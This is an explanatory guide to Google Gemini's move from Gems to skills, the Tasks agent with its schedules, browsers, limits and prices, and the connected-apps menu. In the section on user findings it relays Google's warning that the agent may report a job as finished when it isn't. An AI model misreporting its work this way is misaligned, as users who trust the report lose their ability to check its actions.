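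| Irrelevant skills added | Relevant skills that the agent opened | Runs in which it opened none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 67.8% | 13.0% |
| 100 | 52.9% | 27.9% |
| 1,000 | 27.6% | 50.8% |

The models could still recognize the right skills. When they only had to choose from the full list, they picked 73.9% of the relevant ones even with 1,000 others present. They missed relevant skills when they also had to read files and plan the work. The other skills' descriptions caused much of this problem. On ten of the tasks, hiding those descriptions raised the share of relevant skills that the agent opened from 18.3% to 63.3%.

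Agents seldom opened a wrong skill. Their usual mistake was to carry on without opening any. This was easy to miss in the results because strong models often completed the task anyway. A smaller check that included Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar results.

Older models had trouble with much smaller collections. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose the right skill from up to 20 more than 90% of the time, but from 200 only about 20% of the time. *SkillRouter* (2026) and *SkillsVote* (2026) study how to find one skill among about 80,000, a problem that matters for public libraries but not for a personal list.

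Having 30 skills in the Gemini app falls between the second and third rows of the table. If Gemini behaves like the models in this test, it will sometimes miss a skill that the user hasn't called by name. Switching off unused skills should help a little.

### What carries over to personal skills

Most of this research concerns professional work. Among the benchmarks listed in *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), one has about 565 software engineering tasks and another draws on 1,883 requests for technical support. It is easier to check automatically whether a program runs than whether a newsletter sounds friendly enough.

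These tests also mostly compare an agent that has a skill with one that has no extra instructions, whereas the choir member's real alternative is to paste the same instructions into the chat each Friday. For the newsletter, a skill would obviously beat no instructions, since Gemini can't follow a 250-word limit that nobody has mentioned. None of the results above compare a skill with pasted instructions. Those two methods would probably produce about equally good newsletters, in which case the skill saves time but doesn't improve the writing.

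The findings about length and selection are more likely to carry over, because they concern how models handle instructions in general. In personal use, though, two people can make the same request and need different skills because their habits differ. Researchers have barely studied this difficulty, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) notes that methods for choosing skills still give it little weight.

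Users can run a small version of these tests themselves. The choir member could paste notes from an old newsletter into three new chats. In the first, the member calls the skill by name. In the second, the skill is off and the member pastes in its instructions. In the third, the skill is on and the member just asks for the choir news. Comparing the first two shows whether the skill does anything that pasted instructions do not, and the third shows whether Gemini finds the skill without being given its name. A model's answers vary, so it is better to repeat the test with a few weeks' notes.

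## How Gems are moved to skills, and what is lost

Google is ending Gems in stages by account type, starting with adults with personal accounts. *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills as Gems retire* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on November 17 that Google was making these users' Gems read-only that day and would remove them on December 17. Businesses and schools have until 2027.

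| Account | Users can't create, edit or run Gems from | Google removes Gems |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, 18 or over | November 17, 2026 | December 17, 2026 |
| Personal, under 18 | No date yet | No date yet |
| Business, enterprise and nonprofit | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Education | June 2027 | June 2027 |

The timetable McNeal reported lists exact dates, March 1 for businesses and June 1 for schools. According to HelenTech's *Google、「Gem」から「スキル」への移行スケジュールを公表* (2026), these are the earliest possible dates, so Google could keep Gems longer. The rows for nonprofits and under-18s rely on *Geminiの「Gem」が11/17に読み取り専用に* (ai-lab, 2026), a Japanese guide that relays Google's help page as of October 25.

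According to ai-lab, people can still open a read-only Gem, but they can't use it. This means they can look up its instructions and download its files but can't ask it anything.

### What happened on November 17

On November 17, Google planned to end support for Gems on personal accounts and to move Gems to the Settings panel for Workspace customers. Two reports from September seem to disagree about this date because they describe different accounts. Gangwar (2026), in *Google is officially killing Gemini Gems*, described a banner in the Gem manager announcing the end of support. Two days later, McNeal reported that Gems would move to Settings and stay usable.

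Google kept to the plan for personal accounts. It is less clear whether Workspace Gems moved to Settings on the scheduled day, because Google did not mention the move in its weekly Workspace summaries of November 20 and 27, which Releasebot copied. Either way, Workspace customers can still use their Gems.

In early December, adults with personal accounts can read their Gems but not run them. According to ai-lab, Google has promised to recreate each Gem as a skill when it removes the Gem. Google wrote in its September banner that it would start migrating Gems on November 17, so it may convert some sooner. But a person who waits for Google to convert a Gem could spend up to a month without a working Gem or its replacement skill.

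### What Google converts

The new skill arrives as a draft in both personal and Workspace accounts. Google's timetable doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that Gemini can apply a skill the user hasn't called, whereas a Gem ran only when someone opened it. If Google switched on 20 converted skills at once, some could affect chats where the user didn't want them. Neither McNeal nor Siddiqui describes how a draft becomes a working skill, but users will probably have to open it on the Skills page, check it and save it.

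A Gem's instructions and description carry over to the skill. Google has not explained how it will adapt them, or whether a skill's instructions have a maximum length. Anyone with a very long Gem may want to check that the end of its instructions wasn't cut off. Names may change too, since a skill's name can't contain spaces. For example, a Gem called "Spanish partner" might become "spanish-partner".

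The description needs the most attention because Gemini uses it to choose the right skill. A Gem's description was a label for people, so "My helper for work stuff" was good enough, but it is too vague for a skill.

Most reference files carry over as well, but Siddiqui lists several kinds that do not:

- audio and video files
- files from GitHub, a site where programmers store code
- compressed archives such as .zip files
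- Microsoft Office files in the old .doc, .xls and .ppt formats

Users can easily save old Office files in a newer format and add them to the skill. Recordings are harder to replace. For example, someone whose Gem used recorded interviews would need transcripts.

If a Gem's files exceed the 100 MB limit for skills, Google leaves out the largest first, according to ai-lab. For example, if a Gem has a 90 MB scanned handbook and ten 2 MB files, 110 MB in total, Google would leave out the handbook, even though dropping a few of the small files would be enough. Until December 17, when the Gem disappears, its owner can download any file that did not carry over. Google describes no way to recover a Gem after that.

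Some Gems also depended on tools that don't yet work in skills. These include Canvas, a space for editing documents and code beside the chat; Deep Research, which searches many web pages and writes a report; Guided Learning, which helps students work through a problem in steps; and video and music generation. When a Gem built for Deep Research becomes a skill, it will keep its instructions but won't be able to use the tool they were written for. Its owner could paste the instructions into an ordinary Deep Research request.

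A persona is part of the instructions, so its wording carries over, but it loses its separate chat.

The biggest gap in Google's explanation is what happens to old chats. Siddiqui's list of what users keep does not include them. Google might leave them in the ordinary chat history, but it would be unwise to count on that. Google's *Create & manage AI mini-apps or custom workflows as Gems* says an ordinary Gem keeps context from past chats, and the converted skill may not have access to that context. A language learner's old chats, with months of corrected mistakes, could be worth more than the Gem's instructions. Copying the useful parts before December 17 is the safe choice.

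### A shared Gem with a file in Drive

Sharing complicates the move. In an invented example, Priya owns the choir's newsletter Gem in a personal account. Tom can edit it, and Lena can only use it. The Gem's only reference file is the season calendar, a Google Sheet in Priya's Drive.

According to Google's (2025) notice introducing sharing, Google stores a Gem in Drive once its owner has shared it, and asks the owner to share the Gem's files through Drive. Priya agreed to share her Gem's files, so Tom and Lena can open the calendar themselves.

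On November 17 the Gem stopped working for all three. The choir sends its newsletter on Fridays, so four more issues are due before the removal on December 17. The members have to write them by hand, paste the Gem's instructions into an ordinary chat, or build a skill.

When Google converts the Gem, Priya should get a draft skill with the same instructions and the calendar attached, because the calendar is a Google Sheet, which is not an excluded format. If it were an old .xls file, Google would leave it out, and the newsletter would lose its list of dates until Priya noticed.

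Sharing permissions carry over too, but it isn't clear what Tom and Lena will see. When someone shares a new skill, the recipient gets an email and can review the skill before installing it. Google has not said whether the same will happen with a converted Gem, or whether Priya has to finish the draft before the others can use it. It is also unclear whether the three will share one skill or have separate copies. If they have separate copies, a change Tom made to the word limit would not reach Priya or Lena.

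Access to the calendar is separate from access to the skill, so a new member would need both. Tom and Lena should still have access to the calendar, because Priya shared it with them in Drive and not only through the Gem.

Priya can make the skill now in the web app and let Tom edit it and Lena view it. But Google may still convert the old Gem in December, which would leave her with two skills that do the same job and have nearly the same description. She should then delete the draft so that Gemini doesn't have to choose between them.

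### Preparing for the removal

ai-lab suggests making a list of all one's Gems, with the purpose, instructions and files of each, and then sorting the files into three groups. Most should carry over. Some might not because the Gem is close to the size limit, and others are in excluded formats and need downloading. People with many Gems can start with those they use every week and let the rest go.

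To rebuild a Gem by hand, the user opens it on a computer, copies its name, description and instructions into a new skill, and adds the files. In late October, users could upload files only on the web and in the Mac app. Skills also require the Keep Activity setting, which saves what a user does in Gemini, so anyone who has switched it off for privacy must turn it back on.

The best way to check the new skill is to give it a request the Gem once answered and compare the answers. Since the Gem no longer runs, the old answer has to come from a saved chat or from the document the user made with it. This is another reason to copy important chats in case they disappear.

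### Automated flows at work

For businesses, the move causes the most trouble in Workspace Studio, where some companies have built flows around the "Ask a Gem" step. By the end of September, Google had stopped letting people add the step to flows. Existing steps work until Gems end, and then any flow that contains one stops entirely.

Automatic conversion does not solve this problem. Google will turn the Gem into a draft skill in the Gemini app, but skills do not sync between the Gemini app and Workspace, as McNeal reported. Suppose a sales manager has a flow that sends the week's customer enquiries to a Gem every Monday and emails the summary to the team. The flow will stop in March, and the Gem's instructions will be in the Gemini app, where the flow can't use them.

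To repair the flow, the manager has to recreate the skill in Workspace Studio and replace the "Ask a Gem" step with "Ask Gemini", which can use skills made there. It makes sense to do this before Gems are removed, while the old flow still runs, so that the manager can compare the two summaries for a few weeks.

The lack of syncing will also be a lasting nuisance. A company that wants Gemini to follow its brand rules in both the Gemini app and Google Docs needs two copies of the same skill. If it changes its slogan, someone has to update both copies, or Gemini will use the old slogan in one place and the new one in the other.

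Google's delay in October left customers less time for this work. HelenTech reported that Google originally planned to bring skills to Workspace apps between October 5 and 12 for organizations that take new features as soon as possible, and between October 19 and mid-November for those on the slower schedule. Google then put skills in Workspace apps on hold and announced them again on November 13. In mid-November it still planned to end business Gems in March. The earliest customers would have had 147 days between October 5 and March 1, but only 108 days were left on November 13.

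### Skills in Workspace Studio and the administrator's controls

Users create these skills in Workspace Studio, and Gemini can apply them there, in flows, and in Workspace apps such as Gmail and Docs. They suit work that a team wants done the same way each time. For example, a support team could save its refund rules in a skill and apply them when answering customers in Gmail.

Only some Workspace customers get skills in apps such as Docs and Gmail. Google's help page for administrators lists the three Business editions, Enterprise Standard and Plus, and an add-on for schools called Google AI Pro for Education. HelenTech's list also includes Enterprise Starter and another add-on, AI Expanded Access. All Workspace customers get skills in the Gemini app, so a school without an add-on can have them there but not in Docs or Gmail.

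Administrators can switch Studio skills on or off for everyone, for one department or for a chosen group, and a group's setting overrides its department's. A law firm could block skills for its lawyers but allow them for five people testing them. A change can take up to 24 hours to apply. Switching skills off also blocks the ones people have already made, so an administrator should first use Studio's logs to help find out who relies on them.

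On that page, Google does not describe a control for skills in the Gemini app. Gem sharing follows the organization's Drive settings, so employees who can share Drive files with outsiders can also share Gems with them. Administrators can turn Gem sharing off for all or part of the organization. Any organization that restricted Gem sharing should check that its restrictions still apply after the Gems become skills.

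According to Google's November 20 summary, copied by Releasebot, administrators can now also decide whether flows may share information with other people, for example by sending email or editing shared files. Organizations can also have Studio store and process their data in the United States or the European Union. A company that rebuilds a flow that emails a summary may find the new version blocked by a restriction that did not exist when it built the old one.

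### Schools

Schools keep Gems longest but have to replace them in more places. Google plans to remove Gems in June 2027 from Google Classroom, its service for setting and collecting schoolwork, and from other companies' learning systems that connect to Gemini. A teacher who has built a Gem as a biology tutor and linked it to a course will have to change both the tutor and the course.

A removal on June 1 would fall during exams or final projects at schools whose summer term runs into July. Google has kept the option of a later date, but teachers can't rely on that when planning the year.

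Age is a bigger problem. Users must be at least 18 to use skills in personal accounts and Workspace Studio. If the same limit applies to the Gemini app in schools, a teacher could turn the biology tutor into a skill, but most pupils could not use it. Only Google could fix this, either by lowering the age limit or by offering schools something else.

Google has been adding tools that could partly replace teachers' Gems. Since early November, according to its summaries in Releasebot, teachers have been able to add Guided Learning to an assignment in Classroom. They can also assign notebooks, in which Gemini works from material the teacher has chosen, and see how students use them. Pupils of all ages can have study notebooks if their school allows it. A notebook could replace a tutor Gem that mainly answered questions about course material. It is less clear what would replace a Gem that was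 useful because of the teacher's own instructions, such as never to give the answer before a pupil has tried twice. Google did not present any of these tools as a replacement for Gems in the summaries.

Teenagers with personal accounts are in a similar position. They can't make skills, but Google has not yet set a date for ending their Gems. If Google ends their Gems before it lowers the age limit for skills, these teenagers will lose their saved instructions altogether.

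### Opal mini-apps

Google also planned to end Opal, a Google Labs experiment, in November, along with the mini-apps people had made with it. In the Gemini app, these mini-apps are called Gems from Google Labs. A person describes an app in plain words, and Opal builds it as a series of steps that can use several AI models. In Google's example, a student uploads lecture notes and gets a study guide with pictures and a short podcast.

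Google's promise to convert Gems does not seem to cover these apps. ai-lab, citing Google's help page, reports that Opal is ending but mentions no conversion. A skill would be a poor substitute because it is a set of instructions with no buttons or screens of its own, and it can't yet make music or video. Someone who built the study guide could save the wording of each step and use it to write a skill that produces the text, but would need another way to make the podcast.

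The apps were also easier to share than skills. Their makers could publish them for anyone to find through Google and use without signing in. A skill works only for people signed in to Gemini, so a club that put a mini-app on its website for visitors needs a different tool. Google had labelled mini-apps experimental and offered them only in English and only to adults with personal accounts, which probably limits the number of people affected.

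### How the plan changed

When news of the change leaked in August, skills were still a paid feature, so free users had good reason to worry. The terms improved over the following weeks.

| When the plan became known | End of Gems in personal accounts | Existing Gems | Skills for free accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 10 | October 20 | Users save or rebuild them | No |
| Early September | November 17 | Users save or rebuild them | No |
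| September 9 | November 17 | Google converts them | No |
| September 28 | From November 17 | Google converts them | Unclear |
| September 29 | November | Google converts them | Yes |
| November 17 | Read-only at once, removed on December 17 | Google converts them to drafts | Yes |

None of the first three versions came from an announcement. The website Testing Catalog found the August notice hidden in the Gemini web app, and the September versions came from unreleased text in the Google app. Android Authority's *Worried about losing Gemini Gems?* (2026) compares two builds of the app from about a week apart. In the earlier build, Google still told users to save or recreate their Gems, but by the later one it promised to convert them automatically.

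Google seems to have dropped that text's October 13 ban on creating and editing Gems, since its help page on October 25 still gave November 17 as the end date for editing.

The most serious complaint was that users had to pay for skills. In August, Android Authority argued that Google should make skills available to everyone if it was going to end Gems. Location was also an obstacle, because skills then worked only in Spark, which Google did not offer in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Nigeria. People there might have lost Gems without being able to buy the replacement.

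Google dropped the subscription requirement from its help page, Gangwar reported. It isn't clear whether the criticism influenced Google. The early plans were unfinished, and Android Authority had suggested from the start that Google might open skills to everyone before ending Gems.

Google has also dealt with some of the practical objections. It converts Gems automatically, so people don't have to copy dozens of them by hand. On the day it made personal Gems read-only, it began letting people share skills and attach more kinds of reference file to them. But it was introducing those features gradually, so some people may have lost the use of their Gems before they could share a skill or attach a file from Drive.

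## How Tasks carries out a job

In Tasks in Gemini, the user sets a job with a task and, if needed, uses a schedule to set when it starts. A skill explains how to do the job. Google's help page for Spark describes tasks, schedules and skills as "the what, when, and how". Only the task is essential, so a user can ask for a list of nearby dentists without a schedule or a skill.

### A business trip to London

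Google's example of a task is "Plan and manage my business trip to London". The details that follow are invented. Maya lives in New York, will land in London at 7:30 on a Tuesday morning and has her first meeting at 11:00.

A user planning a trip to see a client gives Gemini the goal, the dates and the address of the client's office. She doesn't have to list the steps, because the agent is meant to work out that the trip needs a flight, a hotel and an itinerary.

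Her travel-booking skill contains her rules for every trip. The hotel must be within a 20-minute walk of the meeting and cost no more than £200 a night, and she must land at least two hours before the first appointment.

Maya also wants a briefing at 8:00 every morning with the day's meetings and addresses. This is a time-based schedule, which can run once or repeat at intervals from an hour to a year. According to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, such a schedule stays in the time zone where the user created it. Her briefing would therefore arrive at 1 p.m. in London, two hours after her first meeting began. Before she leaves, she should ask Gemini to change the schedule to London time.

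An event triggers Maya's other schedule, which Google words as "When my flight is delayed, notify me and propose an update to my itinerary". Suppose the plane will now land at 10:00. The skill requires two hours between landing and the first appointment, so the 11:00 meeting no longer fits, and Gemini should suggest noon or later. Maya asked only for a proposal, so she still decides whether to move the meeting. If she agrees, Gemini can use an email-writing skill to word the message to the client.

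The flight schedule works only if Gemini detects the delay in time. Google offers two kinds of event trigger. A Gmail monitor starts a task when an email matching a filter arrives, and a topic monitor follows subjects such as news, finance, sports and local events. Google does not say which would detect a delayed flight. A Gmail monitor seems more likely, since airlines email their passengers, but then the task can't start until the airline's email arrives.

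Google also warns that monitors are "still not ideal" for fast-moving information or urgent jobs, such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale. A delay announced an hour before departure is nearly as urgent. The schedule would be more useful for a delay announced the evening before. Maya should keep the airline's own alerts on either way.

She has to create the flight schedule by describing it to Gemini, because the form for making schedules by hand covers only time-based ones. She can test the morning briefing with a "Run now" command. Both schedules belong to the London task's thread, its running conversation, and deleting the thread deletes them too. That is convenient after the trip, unless she has also set up something permanent in the thread, such as a monthly expense reminder.

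### From request to result

Maya switches the Gemini app from Chat to Task, types her goal and attaches the client's agenda. She can add files from her computer, Google Drive or a notebook. Gemini then shows its plan. For this trip, a sensible plan would be to read the client's emails, check Maya's calendar, compare flights and hotels, and write an itinerary.

It is worth reading the plan carefully, because correcting a mistake such as the wrong week takes one sentence at this point, but later it could mean changing a flight, a hotel and several calendar entries. For jobs on the web, Gemini chooses which sites to visit. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users to check that Gemini has understood the request and their personal information before they click "Start Task".

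The agent can use connected apps, earlier chats, the user's location and websites where the user is signed in. Since July 13, it has been able to search several sources at once for complex tasks, so it could look for the client's emails while comparing flights.

Maya can leave the app while Gemini works. When she returns, she can open a work panel beside the thread. The panel lists Gemini's completed, current and upcoming steps. It also lists the files Gemini has read or changed, which she can click to open. If the itinerary has an old meeting time, she can check this list to see whether Gemini read the client's latest agenda or an earlier draft. She can also pause schedules in the panel and see which skills and apps Gemini is using.

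When Gemini needs information or a decision, it asks in the thread and sends a notification. Google skips the phone notification if the user already has the thread open on the web. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, also need the user's approval. Google advises people to check on their tasks regularly. A question that arrives while Maya is asleep, for example, could delay the hotel booking until morning.

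The finished itinerary might be a Google Doc, which Maya can edit beside the thread in the web app. Gemini can also add the meetings to her calendar. To undo a change in a Workspace app, she follows a link in Gemini's confirmation and corrects the entry in that app, so she could have to fix ten wrong calendar entries one by one by hand.

### The local and remote browsers

Many travel sites have no connected app, so the agent has to use them through a browser, as a person would. It can work in the user's own copy of Chrome, called the local browser, or in a remote browser that runs on Google's computers.

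| | Local browser | Remote browser |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Chrome on the user's computer | A remote computer |
| Access to accounts | Every site where the user is signed in | Sites where the user has signed in during a task |
| If the user's computer is off | Browsing stops, though Gemini may switch to the remote browser | Browsing continues |
| Where browsing data stays | On the user's computer | On the remote computer |
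| Where to delete that data | Chrome's settings | Gemini's settings |

The local browser is better for accounts the user already has open. For example, Gemini can search for member rates through Maya's hotel loyalty account without asking her to sign in again. The first time Gemini needs the web on a computer, Chrome asks for permission to connect to the agent. After that, Gemini asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing. With the user's permission, Gemini can also sign in to sites with logins saved in Google Password Manager, which does not share the passwords with Gemini in Chrome.

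The computer has to stay awake and Chrome has to stay open. If Maya closes her laptop to leave for the airport, Gemini may carry on in the remote browser, but it will get stuck if the hotel's site requires a password there. Google advertised an agent that works around the clock, which is true of research on public websites, but a booking that requires a login may have to wait for the user.

To resume the job, Maya opens the remote browser from the work panel, clicks "Take over task", signs in and returns control to Gemini. She should type the password on the hotel's page, not in the task thread. If the site offers "Sign in with Google", Gemini can use that instead once she confirms.

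The agent can also run code on a remote computer. After the trip, for example, it could convert a list of expenses from pounds to dollars and add them up.

The Stop button in Chrome's side panel ends the browsing but not the task. Gemini then looks for another way to finish, possibly the remote browser, though it may give up. The Stop button in the task's text box cancels the whole task, so it is the one to use if Gemini is booking the wrong hotel.

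Google gives conflicting information about whether schedules run when the user's device is off. It says on its schedules page that the agent runs in the cloud and keeps working, but warns on the main help page that schedules will not run. The warning probably applies only to schedules that need the user's browser or files on a Mac. Maya's briefing uses email and calendar data stored online, so it should arrive with her laptop closed, but she could test this at home before the trip.

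### What data stays behind

After a task, the remote browser keeps cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize a signed-in visitor, so the user does not have to sign in again next time. Maya's hotel account may therefore stay open on the remote computer after she has forgotten about the booking. The computer that runs code also keeps its files for later sessions.

The agent's settings have separate delete buttons for browser data and for code and its files. Gemini may also delete saved browser data by itself, and the user then has to sign in to websites again. Neither button affects data in the local browser, which users can delete in Chrome. Chrome's history marks the sites Gemini visited with an icon.

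Switching off the agent deletes both kinds of remote data but only pauses tasks and schedules. Task threads and any files Gemini made stay in place. Paused tasks and schedules resume automatically when the user switches the agent back on, including any unwanted schedule the user hasn't deleted first.

### Limits on tasks and schedules

A user can have 15 tasks running at once and 50 active schedules. Gemini Agent, the experimental tool that came before Spark, had tighter limits. In spring 2026, Google allowed Ultra subscribers three Gemini Agent tasks at a time and 200 requests a day.

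Few people will need 15 simultaneous tasks. Users are more likely to reach the Gemini app's general usage limit, which Google has based on computing effort since May 2026. A long task with many steps uses more of the allowance than a short question. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. Google sets the limits for paid plans as multiples, which the table converts to multiples of the free allowance.

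| Plan | Allowance compared with a free account |
|---|---|
| AI Plus | 2 times |
| AI Pro | 4 times |
| AI Ultra, lower tier | 20 times |
| AI Ultra, higher tier | 80 times |

Maya can't work out from these figures how many trips she could plan on a free account, since Google describes the free allowance only as "standard limits". Some users found the new system too strict. Within about a week of introducing it, Google capped how much of the allowance a single prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro could use, according to 9to5Google's *Google adjusts Gemini’s new usage limits in response to complaints* (2026). Google also planned to sell extra credits.

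A schedule does not run if its owner has reached the usage limit or already has 15 tasks running. Google does not describe a way to make up a missed run. If Maya gives Gemini a large research job late at night, she could reach her usage limit and the 8:00 briefing would not run. Schedules can also start late when many people are using Gemini.

Free accounts are also restricted to schedules that run at most once a day, as Kowalski (2026) reported in *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries*. That allows a morning briefing but not an hourly check of hotel prices.

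Gemini in Chrome has its own daily limit of 20 multi-step jobs for Pro subscribers and 200 for Ultra subscribers. It is unclear whether web jobs that begin in Tasks count towards this limit.

Google wrote its rules for cancelled subscriptions when only subscribers could use the agent. Under those rules, tasks in progress finish and schedules pause, but Google deletes neither. Where Tasks is now free, a person who cancels Pro presumably keeps the agent with the lower allowance. An hourly schedule would conflict with the free limit, so anyone who relies on one should check it after cancelling.

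### The model and software behind the agent

Spark launched on Gemini 3.5 and the Antigravity harness (the software around the model), according to The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026). Antigravity is also the name of a Google platform where programmers use agents to build software. PhoneArena's *Every Gemini update Google announced at I/O 2026* (2026) says Spark could keep working while the user's laptop was closed because it ran on virtual machines (simulated computers) in Google's cloud.

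The free version that Google released on November 17 uses a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Google also offers Gemini 4 Argon in a paid plan, but it is unclear whether Tasks uses it. In its November announcement, quoted in らぼまる's *Google、Gemini 4 Hydrogenを無料展開 複雑タスク対応* (2026), Google describes the virtual machines as "hardware-isolated", meaning that hardware as well as software helps keep each machine's data separate.

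It is also unclear whether Google still uses the Antigravity harness. A different harness could change how often the agent succeeds, as it did in SkillsBench.

### The interface after the renaming

Before October, people using the web app clicked "Switch to Spark" in the sidebar to enter a separate area with its own pages for tasks, schedules and skills. They now use the switch between Chat and Task instead.

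In the phone apps, a page called Scheduled replaced the Spark entry in the menu. Despite its name, it lists current and past tasks as well as ongoing ones. Google also replaced the "Recents" list with one called "All", which combines chats and tasks. Kerns describes a filter for showing only chats or only tasks. Maya can now find her London task beside the chat in which she first discussed the trip, but someone with several daily schedules may need the filter to find an old conversation.

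Ordinary chats have an older feature, scheduled actions, that also runs a prompt at a set time. In spring 2026, paying users could have up to ten active actions. Google warns in several places that scheduled actions are separate from the agent's schedules, so a person looking for a missing morning summary may have to check both.

### Prices and availability

The agent's lowest price fell from $100 a month to nothing in six months. When Google announced Spark, it cut the top Ultra tier from $250 to $200 and added the $100 tier below it, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Google IO 2026 Recap*. In July, Americans could get Spark with AI Pro, which was the cheapest plan that included it before the free release, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*.

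| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| Late May | Ultra subscribers in the United States, as Google had planned |
| June 17 | More countries, but not Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, India, Japan, South Korea or most of Europe |
| July 14 | Ultra subscribers wherever the Gemini app works, except the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria |
| July 16 | Pro subscribers in the United States, in English |
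| November 17 | Free users in the United States, Australia, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea |
| December 2 | Free users in 184 more countries and territories |

Five of the six countries in the November release were among those Google had left out in June, so their wait was not long. Europe has waited longer, and Google has still not opened Tasks to free users in the European Economic Area or the United Kingdom. Kárník (2026) points out in *Agent Gemini Tasks je nově zdarma ve 190 zemích* that Czech users have been hearing about the agent since spring.

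Google's Josh Woodward credited the December expansion to new Gemini models and wrote that Google hoped to bring Tasks to Europe "next", but gave no date. Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, attributes the delay to privacy rules. That is plausible for an agent that reads people's email and uses their accounts, but Google has not given this explanation itself.

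The new free users do not get every feature. Google introduced phone calls to businesses and requests by text message or forwarded email in the United States first. Its summer rules also required the Keep Activity setting and limited the agent to adults with personal accounts, which excluded work and school accounts.

### What users have found

There is very little independent evidence of how well the agent works. The most detailed account by an ordinary user is *Gemini Ultra AI with Spark*, a post by Bob_E on Google's developer forum. Bob_E bought an Ultra subscription to try Spark and asked it to search for a family vacation and clean up an inbox. These two jobs used up what Bob_E took to be the day's allowance in less than 90 minutes, and Spark then returned only errors.

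Bob_E was also unimpressed by the jobs themselves, arguing that any other AI could have done the vacation search and that the clean-up mostly automated features Gmail already had. Comparing an agent with existing tools is a fair test of whether it is worth paying for. A plain list of hotels doesn't require an agent, but planning Maya's trip would be more demanding because Gemini has to combine emails, calendar entries and hotel prices.

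Even the cheaper Ultra plan has 20 times the allowance of a free account, so if the same two jobs took as much computing today, a free user would run out after about a twentieth of the work. This estimate may well be too pessimistic, because Bob_E used the earlier Spark, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen may need less computing per job. But it is a good reason to begin with a small task and see how much of the allowance it uses.

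*Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. Its examples include the phone call to book a car service, searching old utility bills and buying a charger. These show what Google wants people to use Tasks for, but they are poor evidence of how often it succeeds, since Woodward, as head of the product, has an incentive to choose jobs that went well.

Rijo notes that the agent still makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user. Google warns that when Gemini browses, it may click the wrong button, put the wrong quantity in a shopping cart or ask the user to take over a step it could have done. It may also report that a job is finished when it isn't. That mistake is the most troublesome for an agent that works unattended, because a user who trusts the report has no reason to check. Maya should make sure the hotel has sent its own confirmation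 before she flies.

Websites can cause failures too, and Rijo asks whether they will let the agent finish its jobs. A better model would not help if a shop blocked automated visitors at the checkout.

Until someone publishes a proper test, users can try the agent on work they can check, such as Woodward's example of utility bills. They could ask for the total of last year's bills and compare it with a total they add up by hand. If the totals differ, the list of files in the work panel will help show whether Gemini missed a bill or added wrongly.

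## The Customize menu and connected apps

Ordinary chats and Tasks can both use connected apps, which users manage in the Customize menu. They open it by clicking Customize in the left-hand menu of the Gemini app, though on the web they may have to click More first. Digital Matters' *Gemini Connected Apps and the New Customize Menu* (2026) describes the page's search box and three tabs.

| Tab | What it lists | What the user can do |
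|---|---|---|
| Discover | Suggested apps and skills | Browse them and click Add |
| Connectors | Apps the user has connected, and others on offer | Connect an app, read about it or disconnect it |
| Skills | The user's skills, and ready-made ones | Add, create, edit or switch off a skill |

Clicking an app under Connectors shows a description, example prompts and a list of what the app can and can't do. To disconnect it, the user opens "More options" and chooses Disconnect.

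Before October, connected apps had a page under "Settings & help", but some people could reach it only through another page called Personal Intelligence. Older instructions may still refer to that page, the Gem manager, or Spark's own pages for skills and apps.

In the October release note, Google also wrote that users could "tailor how Gemini responds" in the new menu. Digital Matters looked for a control that did this but could not confirm one by October 19. Google may have meant skills, such as the one that copies the user's writing style.

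### When each account got the menu

HelenTech's *Gemini アプリに「カスタマイズ」メニューが追加。「スキル」と「コネクタ」を 1 か所で管理* (2026) reported that a 15-day rollout of the menu began on October 13 for personal accounts and all Workspace customers. Work accounts should therefore have had the menu before November, by around October 28. The writer had already had it for more than a week on both a personal and a work account.

Skills took longer to reach work accounts, so some employees may have had the menu before they could use skills.

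The menu is only for signed-in users aged 18 or over, although Google lets younger people connect some apps. In August, PPC Land's *Google adds Granola to Gemini 12 days after it was sued* found a minimum age of 13 for Spotify, Canva and Instacart, but 18 for OpenTable, Dropbox and Zillow. A 15-year-old can therefore connect Spotify only outside the Customize menu.

### The range of apps

Google has added partners quickly. In May, 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Extended’ thinking level, new 3rd-party app integrations* (2026) listed GitHub, Spotify, WhatsApp and the textbook publisher OpenStax as the outside apps then available. Larger groups followed in August (Lowe, 2026, *Now you can connect even more of your favorite apps and services*) and September (McNeal, 2026, *Gemini just got a big upgrade with new connected apps*). By October, Google was advertising more than 40 apps and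 services.

| Kind | Examples | What people use them for |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Instacart, OpenTable | Ordering groceries, reserving tables |
| Creative work | Adobe, Canva, Wix | Editing photos, designs and websites |
| Files and office work | Dropbox, Airtable, Granola | Storing files, organizing data, summarizing meetings |
| Events and travel | Ticketmaster, SeatGeek, GetYourGuide | Finding tickets and tours |
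| Home and health | Zillow, Zocdoc, Peloton | Finding homes and doctors, exercising |
| Music and messages | Spotify, iHeartRadio, WhatsApp | Listening, calling and messaging |
| Google's own apps | Workspace, Photos, YouTube | Searching email, pictures and videos |

The number of connected apps depends on what one counts. Digital Matters found 83 entries in Google's table on October 19, but these included phone makers' apps, such as Samsung Notes, that work only on certain devices.

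Most of the apps work only in English in the United States, and a smaller selection is available in other English-speaking regions, Brazil and India. Users in Japan can open the Customize menu, but some of the apps are missing. An app that works in chats may not work in Tasks. OpenTable, Canva and Instacart began working with the agent on July 1, and Dropbox and Zillow followed on July 7, according to Releasebot.

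### How a connection works

On the web and on iPhones, connected apps work only when the Keep Activity setting is on. To use an app, the user picks it under Connectors, or types @ in a chat and chooses it from the list. If the app isn't connected yet, the user may need to grant permission first.

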